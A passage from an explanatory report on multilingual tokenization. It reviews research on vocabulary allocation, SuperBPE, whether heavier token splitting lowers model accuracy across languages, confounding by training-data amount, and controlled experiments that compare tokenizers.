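Some languages could not reach the target token count with any vocabulary size between 8,192 and 262,144 entries, and no single target suits Telugu, Khmer and German together. The target that brought all the languages' counts closest together was about 69,000 tokens, far more than English needs with a large vocabulary. The counts are therefore closer partly because languages that are easy to compress get small vocabularies, which split their texts into more tokens.

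This implies that dividing a shared tokenizer's vocabulary entries equally among languages would not produce equal token counts. It also means the frequency threshold can't fully explain the gaps, since two languages with equal shares of the training data can still need different numbers of entries.

### Allowing merges across spaces

To test whether spaces cause some of the gap, the researchers used SuperBPE, a version of BPE that can create tokens that span spaces, such as "of the". It builds a vocabulary in the usual way, keeps part of it (90% here), and fills the remaining places with merges that may cross spaces. If needing at least one token per word puts languages with many short words at a disadvantage, removing that requirement should help them most.

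SuperBPE needed fewer tokens than ordinary BPE at all six vocabulary sizes tested. Switching from BPE to SuperBPE also lowered the R² for spaces, from 0.157 to 0.057 with 65,536 vocabulary entries and from 0.247 to 0.111 with 262,144. Spaces thus appear to cause part of the differences between languages. The remaining link is unsurprising, because SuperBPE still learned nine tenths of each vocabulary without letting tokens cross spaces.

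The evidence that SuperBPE narrows the overall gap is weaker. The researchers report a smaller spread at every vocabulary size, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 114,688 entries. Training also failed for some languages, so they compared 97 languages under BPE with 66 to 74 under SuperBPE. If the missing languages were unusual, leaving them out would by itself narrow the spread.

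Combining SuperBPE with a separate vocabulary size for each language should work better than either change alone. The fitted curves predict nearly equal token totals at targets between 48,000 and 57,000, compared with 69,000 for ordinary BPE, so languages would give up less compression to become equal. The researchers did not train these tokenizers. Even after both changes, languages that need more characters for the same content, or more bytes per character, would still differ from the rest.

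### Changing the mix in a shared tokenizer

Languages that share a tokenizer compete for vocabulary entries. A developer can measure the effect of this competition by comparing the shared tokenizer with single-language tokenizers built from the same text. Felix Stollenwerk made this comparison in *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3*. Each single-language tokenizer split its own language into fewer tokens per word than the shared tokenizer did. The gap was small for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and English, and clearly larger for Icelandic, which had less text.

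The Icelandic tokenizer was trained on the Icelandic text used to train the shared one. That text was enough to build a better vocabulary, so the shared tokenizer's weaker result must come from the other languages taking most of the entries. Enlarging the shared vocabulary from 10,000 to 64,000 entries also added fewer entries for Icelandic than for the other languages, as expected if most of the new entries went to languages with more text.

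*MultiSlav* (2025), a project on translation between Slavic languages, compared tokenizers trained on each language's natural share of the text with tokenizers trained on an equal number of sentences per language. Equal sampling made the tokenized sentences shorter on average and more similar in length, even though the two vocabularies shared most of their tokens. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) tested BPE, WordPiece and Unigram on balanced text in nine languages and concluded that balance is important when training a tokenizer.

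A balanced mix doesn't score best on every measure. In *Phonemes to the Rescue*, Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026) trained 32 tokenizers on ordinary text in 18 languages, one for each combination of two methods, four vocabulary sizes and four mixes: equal bytes, equal content, natural proportions, and natural proportions smoothed with α = 0.3. The tokenizer with the best average rank used BPE, 200,000 entries and natural proportions, the least balanced mix. But only two of the ten measures behind that ranking concern equality between languages. The others reward properties such as short sequences or a vocabulary with few unused entries.

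### The effect of the method

Even with plenty of training text, a language's words can be split into too many tokens if the tokenization method blocks useful merges. When Regmi and colleagues tested the letters-only rule, Nepali made up half of the training text in bytes, but its words took nearly four times as many tokens as English words. Correcting the rule and training on the same text removed most of that gap.

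The choice between BPE and Unigram also matters more when several languages share a vocabulary. Yavuz and colleagues trained tokenizers with 128,000 entries on English alone and on a mix of 50% English and 12.5% each of German, Spanish, Turkish and Chinese. Unigram needed 18.5% more tokens than BPE on English text and 39.6% more on a test set in all five languages.

BPE and Unigram differ in their goal (few tokens or a high likelihood) and in how they reach it (merging or pruning), so the researchers created two hybrids to separate the effects of these two differences. The table shows how many more tokens each method needed than BPE, first in English and then in the five-language test.

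| | Builds by merging | Prunes a long list |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for few tokens | BPE | +7.4%, +26.5% |
| Aims for high likelihood | +0.5%, +0.9% | Unigram: +18.5%, +39.6% |

Both pruning methods fell further behind in the five-language test, while the goal made almost no difference among methods that merge. Yavuz and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the shared vocabulary. However, the test text changed along with the vocabulary, and the totals don't show which languages needed the extra tokens. Pruning may work less well for Chinese or Turkish, whatever their share. All five languages have plenty of digital text, so the result may not hold for low-resource languages.

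Such differences in splitting don't translate directly into differences between models. In *MultiSlav*, translation scores varied across tokenizer mixes and vocabulary sizes by only about half a point on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A tokenizer can also change how much text a model learns from. Training software packs documents into sequences with a fixed number of tokens and may discard what doesn't fit. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), this step discarded between 30% and 44% of the text, depending on the tokenizer. With an English-only tokenizer, Tamil's share of the remaining text was 41% lower than its share of the text originally drawn.

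## Whether heavier splitting goes with lower accuracy

Models still score lower in many languages than in English, but the gap varies a lot with the model and the task. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its current models' scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions, as a percentage of each model's own English score:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
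|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On this test, the strongest model scores nearly as well in other languages as in English, even in Yoruba. Accuracy can be high even when a language takes more tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 uses 45% more tokens for French than for English, but its French score is 99.3% of its English score.

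Open models tend to lose more accuracy than proprietary ones in languages with less digital text. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical tests in nine languages, five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text. The gap was 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a gap of 30 points or more. Google's open Gemma models scored almost 99% in the languages with the most text, but all the models tested scored between 60% and 69% in languages with little or none, where guessing would give 50%.

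Models also translate less well in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 for high-resource languages, 91.6 for medium-resource ones and 79.4 for low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 for low-resource languages. According to *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores over successive model releases rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones. The best recent models reach about 0.74 for low-resource languages.

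### Fertility and exam scores in African languages

These gaps could come from the tokenizer, from a lack of training text, or from both. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, looked for a link with the tokenizer by testing 11 models on AfriMMLU, which has 9,000 multiple-choice questions on five subjects in 16 African languages. They could compute fertility (tokens per word) for every model except OpenAI's o1. For each of the other ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line that predicts a language's accuracy from its fertility. The steepest was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics:

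accuracy = 95.3% − 18.5 percentage points × tokens per word

It predicts 58.3% for a language with two tokens per word and 39.8% for one with three. Guessing would give 25%.

All 50 lines sloped downwards, but only 24 were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 50 tests, two or three would reach that level by chance, and 12 remained significant after a correction for this. In those 12, accuracy was 7.9 to 18.5 points lower for each extra token per word. The link was strongest in microeconomics and geography and weakest in a subject called global facts. In 14 of the 50 cases, fertility accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in accuracy between languages. The 50 results also aren't independent, since they come from the same languages and questions.

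Lundin and colleagues wrote in their March 2026 AfricaNLP workshop paper that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy". In their revised version, they more cautiously report that the link is significant in about half of the cases. None of the 12 strongest results came from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had the smallest gaps between English and the African languages. The table shows seven of the 11 models, with o1 and R1 as the two reasoning models:

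| Model | English | African languages (average) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.6% | 75.6% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% | 67.1% | 22.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.2% | 62.3% | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 62.2% | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4% | 54.0% | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8% | 51.1% | 34.7 |
| Phi-4 | 77.4% | 37.0% | 40.4 |

DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model and with the same tokenizer, so both split African words in the same way. R1's gap was a third smaller than V3's, and its accuracy fell less steeply with fertility in four of the five subjects. Better training can therefore remove part of the gap without changing the vocabulary.

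### Whole words and exam scores in 11 languages

In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) calculated six measures, including fertility, for 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. None of the measures predicted how well 22 models did on six English tests of reasoning and knowledge. The strongest correlation, between fertility and MMLU-Pro scores, was −0.38. It was not significant and shrank to −0.26 after Chiu adjusted for model size. One likely reason for the weak correlations is that the tokenizers split English similarly. They all keep between 58% and 73% of English words whole, which leaves little variation to compare with the scores.

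Chiu did find a link across languages, using seven models' scores in 11 languages on MMLU-ProX, a translated version of MMLU-Pro. The analysis allowed each model its own average score and adjusted for its number of parameters. The first column of figures below shows how many points the score changed when a measure rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between observations. The second also adjusts for the share of the vocabulary in the language's script, a rough sign of how much text the language had.

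| Measure | Change in score | Change after adjusting for script |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept whole (single-token retention rate) | +5.7 | +5.2 |
| Characters per token | +5.0 | +4.1 |
| Tokens per character | −5.0 | −4.0 |
| Tokens per character, relative to English | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Bytes per token | +2.1 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Tokens per word (fertility) | −1.3 (not significant) | −1.9 |

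The share of words kept whole was the best predictor, and it remained significant whichever language Chiu left out. Fertility was a weaker predictor, perhaps because Chiu split text into words at spaces, so a Japanese "word" can be a whole phrase with dozens of tokens.

The companies don't publish how much training text they used in each language, so Chiu also tried the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a substitute. The effect of whole words fell from 5.7 to 4.3 points but was still significant. Adjusting for each model's total training text made almost no difference, but that total doesn't show how much of the text was in Hindi or Thai.

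Another comparison used five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that share a tokenizer and a mix of training text. A tenfold increase in size raised the English score by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8. The tokenizer keeps 64% of English words whole and 4% of Hindi words. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the share of words kept whole and the gain from size was 0.91, or 0.78 after adjusting for the number of Wikipedia articles.

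Chiu describes this as a controlled experiment, with the tokenizer kept the same. The comparison rules out differences between model families, but it can't show whether Hindi gained less because Qwen2.5 splits Hindi words or because the model was trained on less Hindi text.

### A task where heavier splitting went with better scores

Heavier splitting doesn't go with lower scores on every task. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, trained mBERT, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on three tasks. In extractive question answering, the model has to copy the answer from a passage. In topic classification, it assigns a text to one of seven topics, such as sports or health. In dialect identification, it has to tell, for example, whether a Swiss German sentence comes from Zurich, Lucerne,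 Basel or Bern. The table shows the correlation between a language's token premium and the model's score.

| Task | mBERT | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive question answering | −0.94 | −0.83 | −0.53 |
| Topic classification | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Dialect identification | +0.48 | +0.64 | −0.38 |

In dialect identification, heavier splitting went with better scores in two of the three models. Kanjirangat and colleagues' explanation is that dialects differ mainly in spelling and word endings, and finer splitting can turn an accent mark or an ending into its own token. A model can use such a token as a clue to the dialect without knowing what the word means. Llama 3.2 did poorly on this task, so the researchers give its negative correlation little weight.

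All these correlations rest on small samples. The dialect scores cover only five datasets, each with two to 18 dialects, so even a correlation of 0.64 could easily be due to chance. The question-answering test has 24 parts but only five languages, since 11 of the parts are varieties of English and seven are varieties of Arabic. mBERT scored about 0.1 on the two Korean parts and between 0.64 and 0.78 on all the others, so Korean has a large influence on the correlation of −0.94. Llama 3.2 never scored above 0.17 out of 1 in topic classification, which suggests it had hardly learned the task.

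Kanjirangat and colleagues also counted how many letters in English and five other high-resource languages had no vocabulary entry of their own. More missing letters went with lower question-answering scores in all three models, but with higher topic scores in Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.2.

A missing letter may do little harm if the vocabulary has longer entries that contain it. MARBERT, a model for Arabic, has no separate entries for many Arabic letters, probably because its tokenizer merged them into longer pieces. MARBERT still identified Arabic dialects much better than mBERT, scoring 0.84 against 0.62.

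### How a correlation can arise without any effect of the tokenizer

Across all 29 languages, a higher token premium went with a lower topic score for Phi-3.5-mini. But when Kanjirangat and colleagues divided the languages into four groups by script and amount of digital text, a higher premium went with a *higher* score within three of the groups (correlations of +0.87, +0.20 and +0.88). The overall correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences between the groups, although the correlations within groups are unstable because each group contains only five to nine languages.

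The most important of these differences is the amount of training text. When a language has little of it, the tokenizer splits its words more heavily, and the model also has less text to learn the language from. Heavy splitting and low accuracy would then occur together even if splitting did no harm, which statisticians call confounding.

In an invented example, accuracy depends only on the amount of text, and each tenfold reduction in text lowers accuracy by 10 points. The same reduction adds half a token per word, because the tokenizer was trained on the same mix of languages.

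| Language | Training text (words) | Tokens per word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 1.5 | 80% |
| B | 10 billion | 2.0 | 70% |
| C | 1 billion | 2.5 | 60% |
| D | 100 million | 3.0 | 50% |

Accuracy in the example is 20 points lower for each extra token per word, a steeper slope than any Lundin and colleagues found, and the correlation is a perfect −1. Yet a better tokenizer for language D would not raise its accuracy, because the example assumes that only the amount of text matters.

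A language with little training text but light splitting can separate the two explanations. Suppose language E also has 100 million words of text but needs only 2.0 tokens per word, because it shares many vocabulary entries with a larger neighbour. If E scores 50%, like D, the amount of text explains the gap, but if it scores 70%, like B, splitting does. A regression that includes both factors makes this comparison across many languages at once, but it needs enough languages like E and an accurate measure of how much training text each language has. The number of Wikipedia articles is a crude substitute, so some of the effect of training text can appear in Chiu's results as an effect of splitting.

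*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how a model internally represents its role as an assistant in 30 languages. Languages with heavier splitting had a weaker representation (a correlation of −0.76) and one less similar to the English one (−0.88). Once the analysis adjusted for each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, splitting no longer predicted the strength of the representation. It still predicted similarity to English, but less well. The study didn't measure accuracy, but the same adjustment would be a reasonable test of any link between splitting and accuracy.

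Lundin and colleagues did not adjust for training text and acknowledge that their results may reflect splitting, lack of data or both. Other studies also leave the question open. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) asked models questions about the languages themselves and found that the amount of digital material best predicted accuracy. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) suggests that tokenization also affects accuracy, citing low scores in languages with non-Latin scripts such as Greek and Japanese, but notes that limited data probably contributes to those scores too.

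Comparing tokenizers within one language keeps differences between languages from affecting the result. *TokEval* found that, within a given language, heavier splitting went with worse prediction of text, measured in bits per byte. On a test set consisting mostly of languages absent from the training text, heavier splitting went with better prediction overall (correlation −0.57).

Comparisons within one language can still be confounded, as *LAMB* (2026) illustrates with Latin. Across 12 tokenizers, lower fertility went with higher scores in recognising parts of speech (correlation −0.94) and names (−0.80). The study attributes this partly to overlap in training text, since a tokenizer that rarely splits Latin words was often trained on the same text as its model. The LAMB model's tokenizer was built from different text and has high fertility for a Latin model, yet the model achieved the highest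 scores.

### Complex words or too little text

Some languages would have many tokens per word even with plenty of training text. Turkish, for example, is agglutinative, meaning it tends to add a separate ending for each grammatical feature, as in *arabaları*, from *araba* (car), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object). Fusional languages, such as Spanish, tend to combine several features in one ending.

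Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed that models do worse on agglutinative languages. Part of their evidence came from comparing the perplexity of 1,989 small models, each trained on a single language, with matched numbers of training tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose from at each step, so lower is better. They then tested three explanations for the gap.

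The first was that tokenizers cut words in the wrong places. Arnett and Bergen checked how often the tokenizer cut words at known boundaries between word parts in 22 languages. It did so more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%), and the rate was not significantly linked to perplexity. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) later adjusted for model size and each language's share of the training text, and found that cuts at these boundaries explained very little of the difference in scores.

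The second explanation was heavier splitting. Agglutinative languages did need more tokens for the same text, but only 3.5% more on average, and the number of tokens had no significant link to perplexity. This is evidence against an effect of mild splitting. But each language had its own tokenizer, with up to 32,000 entries, so the result is only weak evidence about a language with a few dozen entries in a shared vocabulary.

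The third explanation was that agglutinative languages had effectively received less training text. Arnett and Bergen tested this on Goldfish, another set of single-language models, whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium (the bytes it needs for the same content, relative to English). Average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that the earlier gap came mainly from unequal amounts of data and that neither type is harder to learn.

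*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes this conclusion. The Goldfish models differed from the earlier ones in their tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and languages, and in how developers measured their training text. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. If the two types of language were equal, a p-value of 0.077 means that a gap at least this large would still appear in about one of every 13 repeats of the experiment, so the result doesn't show that the gap has gone.

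Their objection to perplexity is more basic, because the choice between two correct translations can decide which model looks better. In an invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a sentence asking whether someone can play chess. An English model has 22 on the translation "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess".

The test of where tokenizers cut words is also flawed, because it checks only one boundary per word. A tokenizer that splits "gathered" into eight single letters gets a perfect score, since one of its cuts falls before "-ed". For agglutinative words, the test doesn't check the boundaries between one ending and the next, and Poelman and colleagues found that tokenizers miss these more often in nearly every language they checked.

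Poelman and colleagues agree that token counts explain the gap poorly, and suggest counting the different tokens that can occur next to a given token within a word. The average count was 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to predict, but the researchers did not train models to test this.

Tokenization and data may also both contribute. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier work, concludes that the gap between languages with simple words and those with complex words becomes much smaller when researchers equalise the effective amount of text and the share of the vocabulary each language gets.

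Poelman and colleagues propose isolating the effect of data by training pairs of models that share a language, a tokenizer and a design. One model in each pair would get 10 megabytes of text, and the other would get 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium. Isolating the effect of the tokenizer requires training every model on the same text but giving each a different tokenizer.

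## Models trained with different tokenizers and the same data

Several research groups have trained models that differ only in their tokenizer and compared their scores in each language. If two models' scores differ by more than retraining with a new random seed would change them, the tokenizer must be the reason. Training a separate model for each tokenizer is expensive, so these models are small, with roughly 0.1 to 3 billion parameters.

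### Equal tokens or equal text

Researchers usually train every model on the same number of tokens, but the amount of text in those tokens depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models each train on a billion tokens of Hindi. If one tokenizer averages six bytes per token and the other three, the first model trains on six gigabytes of Hindi and the second on three. The first model will probably predict Hindi better, but researchers can't tell from this comparison whether the longer tokens or the extra text helped.

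The differences in practice are smaller but still matter. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* reports that when a language was left out of the tokenizer's training text, the model processed less text in that language, with a median reduction of 18% across 30 languages.

Researchers can also give every model the same text instead of the same number of tokens. A model whose tokenizer splits words heavily then processes more tokens, so it trains for more steps and uses more computing time. Using equal text is the better way to test the effect of splitting, but a developer with a fixed budget needs the result for equal tokens.

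Vocabulary size can also distort a comparison, because every entry adds a vector to the model. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) trained models with nominally 350 million parameters, but the actual count ranged from 337 million with a 32,000-entry vocabulary to 566 million with 256,000 entries.

### Early experiments on translation and word labels

*How Good is Your Tokenizer?* reported that Google's multilingual mBERT usually scored lower than models made for a single language, and that models did better with a tokenizer dedicated to their language.

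Zhang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance*, tested how uneven the mix of languages in a tokenizer's training text can be before translation gets worse. They paired English with each of seven languages and trained tokenizers on two million sentences, varying the English share from none to all. They limited the vocabulary to 5,000 entries so that more entries for one language would leave fewer for the other. For each language pair, they trained all the translation models on the same text.

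Translation quality changed little for languages in Latin script. Scores for translating into Icelandic and Danish dropped only when English made up 99.999% of the sample, which left 20 sentences in the other language. Tagalog and Indonesian scores did not drop even then. Chinese scores fell once English reached 90%, by which point about a tenth of the Chinese tokens were unknown. Greek and Tamil scores fell at 99.9%, when the tokenizer was splitting both languages almost into single letters. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, scores for Chinese, Greek and Tamil fell only at higher shares of English.

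Taking English sentences out of the sample did little harm, because text in the other languages contains English words. Letters from a to z made up 2.6% of the characters in the Chinese text. When the researchers deleted these letters from a sample that had almost no English sentences, the English-to-Chinese score fell from 17.7 to 0.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

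Balanced tokenizer training samples tended to work best, and 12 of the 14 translation directions had their highest score with between 10% and 90% English. But the model's training mix mattered more. In a single model for all 14 directions, changing only the tokenizer's mix moved the average score by at most 0.4 points, while changing only the model's mix moved it by up to 1.4. For Tagalog, which had the least translated text, the score for translation from English was 27.9 when the tokenizer had equal shares and the model had a flattened mix. Giving the tokenizer natural shares lowered it to 27.5, and giving the model natural shares lowered it to 16.9.

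In *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023) studied vocabulary allocation, or how much of a shared vocabulary serves each language. They trained small models to fill in hidden tokens, first in six languages and then in 20, always with a 120,000-entry vocabulary. One tokenizer used BPE, another used Unigram, and a third, TokMix, averaged the token probabilities of separate Unigram tokenizers for each language and kept the most probable tokens.

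The researchers measured allocation by the average length of a token and by the average rank of the tokens in running text, where the language's most common token has rank 1. A high average rank means that the text uses many different vocabulary entries.

They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors. These are the averages for 20 languages:

| | Unigram | TokMix | BPE |
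|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 2.89 | 3.23 | 3.43 |
| Average rank | 623 | 689 | 809 |
| Parts of speech | 54.0 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 58.9 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Grammatical relations | 43.7 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Predicting hidden tokens | 52.6 | 44.8 | 40.5 |

Models with longer tokens were much better at labelling words but no better at judging sentences. Part of the gain may come from the test's design, because the classifier for parts of speech and names used only the vector of each word's first token. This could favour tokenizers that keep words whole.

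The fourth tokenizer in the six-language experiment doesn't fit the pattern. It gave each language its own 20,000 entries and shared none between them, so the Spanish "a" (to) and the English "a" had different vectors. It had low allocation by both measures, yet it matched BPE on parts of speech and grammatical relations. Keeping languages apart can apparently make up for having fewer entries, but it also made it harder for a model to apply what it had learned in one language to another. When trained in one Latin-script language and tested in another, the classifier for names scored 7 to 11 points lower with this tokenizer than with the others.

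*Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training*, by Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024), varied the tokenization method and vocabulary size for models that generate text. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, by Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), reports that this study and similar ones generally did not find that tokenizers producing fewer tokens led to better models.

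### A small model with a multilingual tokenizer

Lotz and colleagues took the tokenizers of six existing model families and trained a small and a large model with each, almost entirely on English. They then trained the models further to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. The table shows scores on MetricX, an automatic measure of translation error (lower is better).

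| Tokenizer | Entries | 350M model: from English | 350M model: into English | 2.7B model: from English | 2.7B model: into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 16.9 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |

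Aya 23's tokenizer, built for 23 languages, gave the best results at both model sizes. Averaged over both translation directions, the small model that used it scored 8.7 (lower is better), which beat the large model with GPT-2's tokenizer (9.6) and matched the large model with GPT-NeoX's. This result came from translation from English, where the small model beat four of the five large models with other tokenizers, while every large model beat it in translation into English. A tokenizer seems to matter more for a language the model writes than for one it only reads. Zhang and colleagues also found translation into English more stable.

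The comparison is not entirely fair, because the "350M" model with Aya 23's tokenizer has 566 million parameters. Multilingual coverage also can't explain the whole ranking, since Llama 2's tokenizer, which Lotz and colleagues class as English-centred, came second at both model sizes, ahead of GPT-4's much larger one. On English multiple-choice tests, tokenizers that did well in small models didn't reliably do well in large ones.

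TokSuite covers more tokenizers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained its 14 models with the same design and starting values on English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian and Farsi, using the tokenizers of existing models. Lopardo and colleagues tested them on dozens of benchmarks. Depending on the language, the best and worst models were 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points apart on average. Vocabulary size also varied, from 259 entries to about 250,000, so the models ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters in total. But vocabulary size can't explain all the differences between the models, because those using the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma tokenizers, which all have around 256,000 entries, were spread across the ranking.

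### Fairer allocation and transfer between languages

Languages with little text depend on transfer, where a model applies what it learned from one language to another. A better tokenizer could help by making the model represent the same content more similarly in both languages. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested this with 39 models of about a billion parameters. Each model was trained either on one language (English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese) or on English and one of the others.

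All the tokenizers had 64,000 entries but were built from samples covering 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. Each language got more entries when the sample covered fewer languages. The researchers compared how the models represented translated sentences internally. They counted a pair of sentences as aligned if each was closer to its translation than to any other sentence.

Fairer allocation made the languages' representations much more similar in the first half of the network. For English and German, the model aligned at least 90% of the sentences by layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer, and by layer 10 with the two-language one. The languages also shared more of the neurons that store facts. The researchers switched off neurons that mattered for a fact in one language and measured how much worse the model recalled that fact in the other. For French, this damage rose from 34% to 56% of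 the damage done by switching off the language's own neurons, and for Arabic from 10% to 33%. It changed little for Chinese.

To measure transfer, they compared a model trained on one language with a model that had seen the same number of tokens of that language plus an equal number in another:

transfer = (loss of the one-language model − loss of the two-language model) ÷ loss of the one-language model

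If a French model has a loss of 1.00 bits per byte and a French-English model has 0.99, the transfer into French is +1%. A negative figure means that adding the second language raised the loss. Across the four languages other than English, transfer from English averaged between −0.19% and −0.69%, depending on which of the four types of tokenizer was used, and the differences were not statistically significant. French benefited most from English, German was about neutral, and Arabic and Chinese did slightly worse with English than without it. This order was the same for all four types of tokenizer.

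Fairer allocation lowered bits per byte (BPB), so the models got better at predicting each language. But all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those with fairer tokenizers were trained on more text, which may have contributed to the improvement. To check whether this also explained the greater similarity of the representations, the researchers compared models that predicted text equally well, and about three quarters of the effect remained.

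All five languages have plenty of text, so the study can't show what would happen to a language that needs transfer. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of tokenizer and languages. Still, the same pattern appeared in all four pairs, which is reasonable evidence that more similar representations aren't enough for one language to benefit from another.

### 54 tokenizers and 31 languages

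*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* reports the largest of these experiments, in which Clara Meister, Gül Sena Altıntaş and Antoine Bosselut trained 123 models. The main comparison covers 54 tokenizers, two from existing models and 52 new ones, each with about 128,000 entries. Each model has 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same 25 gigabytes of text. English makes up 37% of that text and Russian 18%. Tamil (17 megabytes) and Bengali (24 megabytes) make up less than 0.1% each.

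The researchers measured bits per byte (BPB) on the same translated sentences in 31 languages. Retraining a model from a new random start typically changed a language's BPB by 0.0023 and the average over all languages by 0.0012. In every language, the choice of tokenizer made a larger difference than the random start did.

The best tokenizer depended on the language. Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language, and for a typical pair of languages, the better of two tokenizers was the same in both about 71% of the time. Results tended to vary more across tokenizers for languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.52 between a language's share of the text and its variation). Many of these languages also have non-Latin scripts, so the study can't fully separate the effect of script from that of the amount of text. The tokenizer with the best average was a good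 compromise, ranking no lower than 11th for any of the ten languages with the least text.

The researchers tested the effect of leaving a language out of a tokenizer's sample by comparing samples that covered English only, the six languages with the most text, the top 21, and all 31. For each language, they took the average BPB with tokenizers whose samples left it out and subtracted the average with tokenizers whose samples included it. To test English, they used a separate tokenizer built without English web pages. The difference was positive for all 31 languages, meaning that results were worse when a language was left out. Chinese had the largest difference, at 0.264, followed by Korean at 0.088.

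Part of this harm arises because the models were trained on a fixed number of tokens, which covered less text in the missing languages. The more text a language lost, the more its BPB tended to rise. Tokenizers built from fewer languages also did somewhat worse in general, so a language's rise in BPB doesn't measure only the effect of leaving that language out.

The researchers also made 25 comparisons that each changed one tokenizer choice. The table shows some of them. "Average" gives all 31 languages equal weight, while "overall" is the result on unseen text mixed in the same proportions as the training text, which is mostly English, Russian, mathematics and code.

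| Change to the tokenizer | Change in average BPB | Change in overall BPB |
|---|---|---|
| Sample with English as its only language | +0.0386 | +0.0332 |
| Sample with only the six largest languages | +0.0202 | +0.0003 (within noise) |
| Sample with only the 21 largest languages | +0.0121 | +0.0006 (within noise) |
| Sample with much more code | +0.0189 | +0.0153 |
| Unigram instead of BPE | +0.0323 | +0.0199 |
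| SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span spaces, instead of BPE | +0.0130 | +0.0105 |
| GPT-2's rule for cutting text into words instead of GPT-4o's | −0.0018 (within noise) | −0.0003 (within noise) |

The English-only sample did more harm than any other change, causing a rise more than 30 times as large as the variation between retrained models. Restricting the sample to six languages did about half as much harm on average but barely affected the overall result. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that dropping 25 languages from the tokenizer had done no harm. Including all 31 languages instead of six improved results in 30 of them and made no measurable difference in English.

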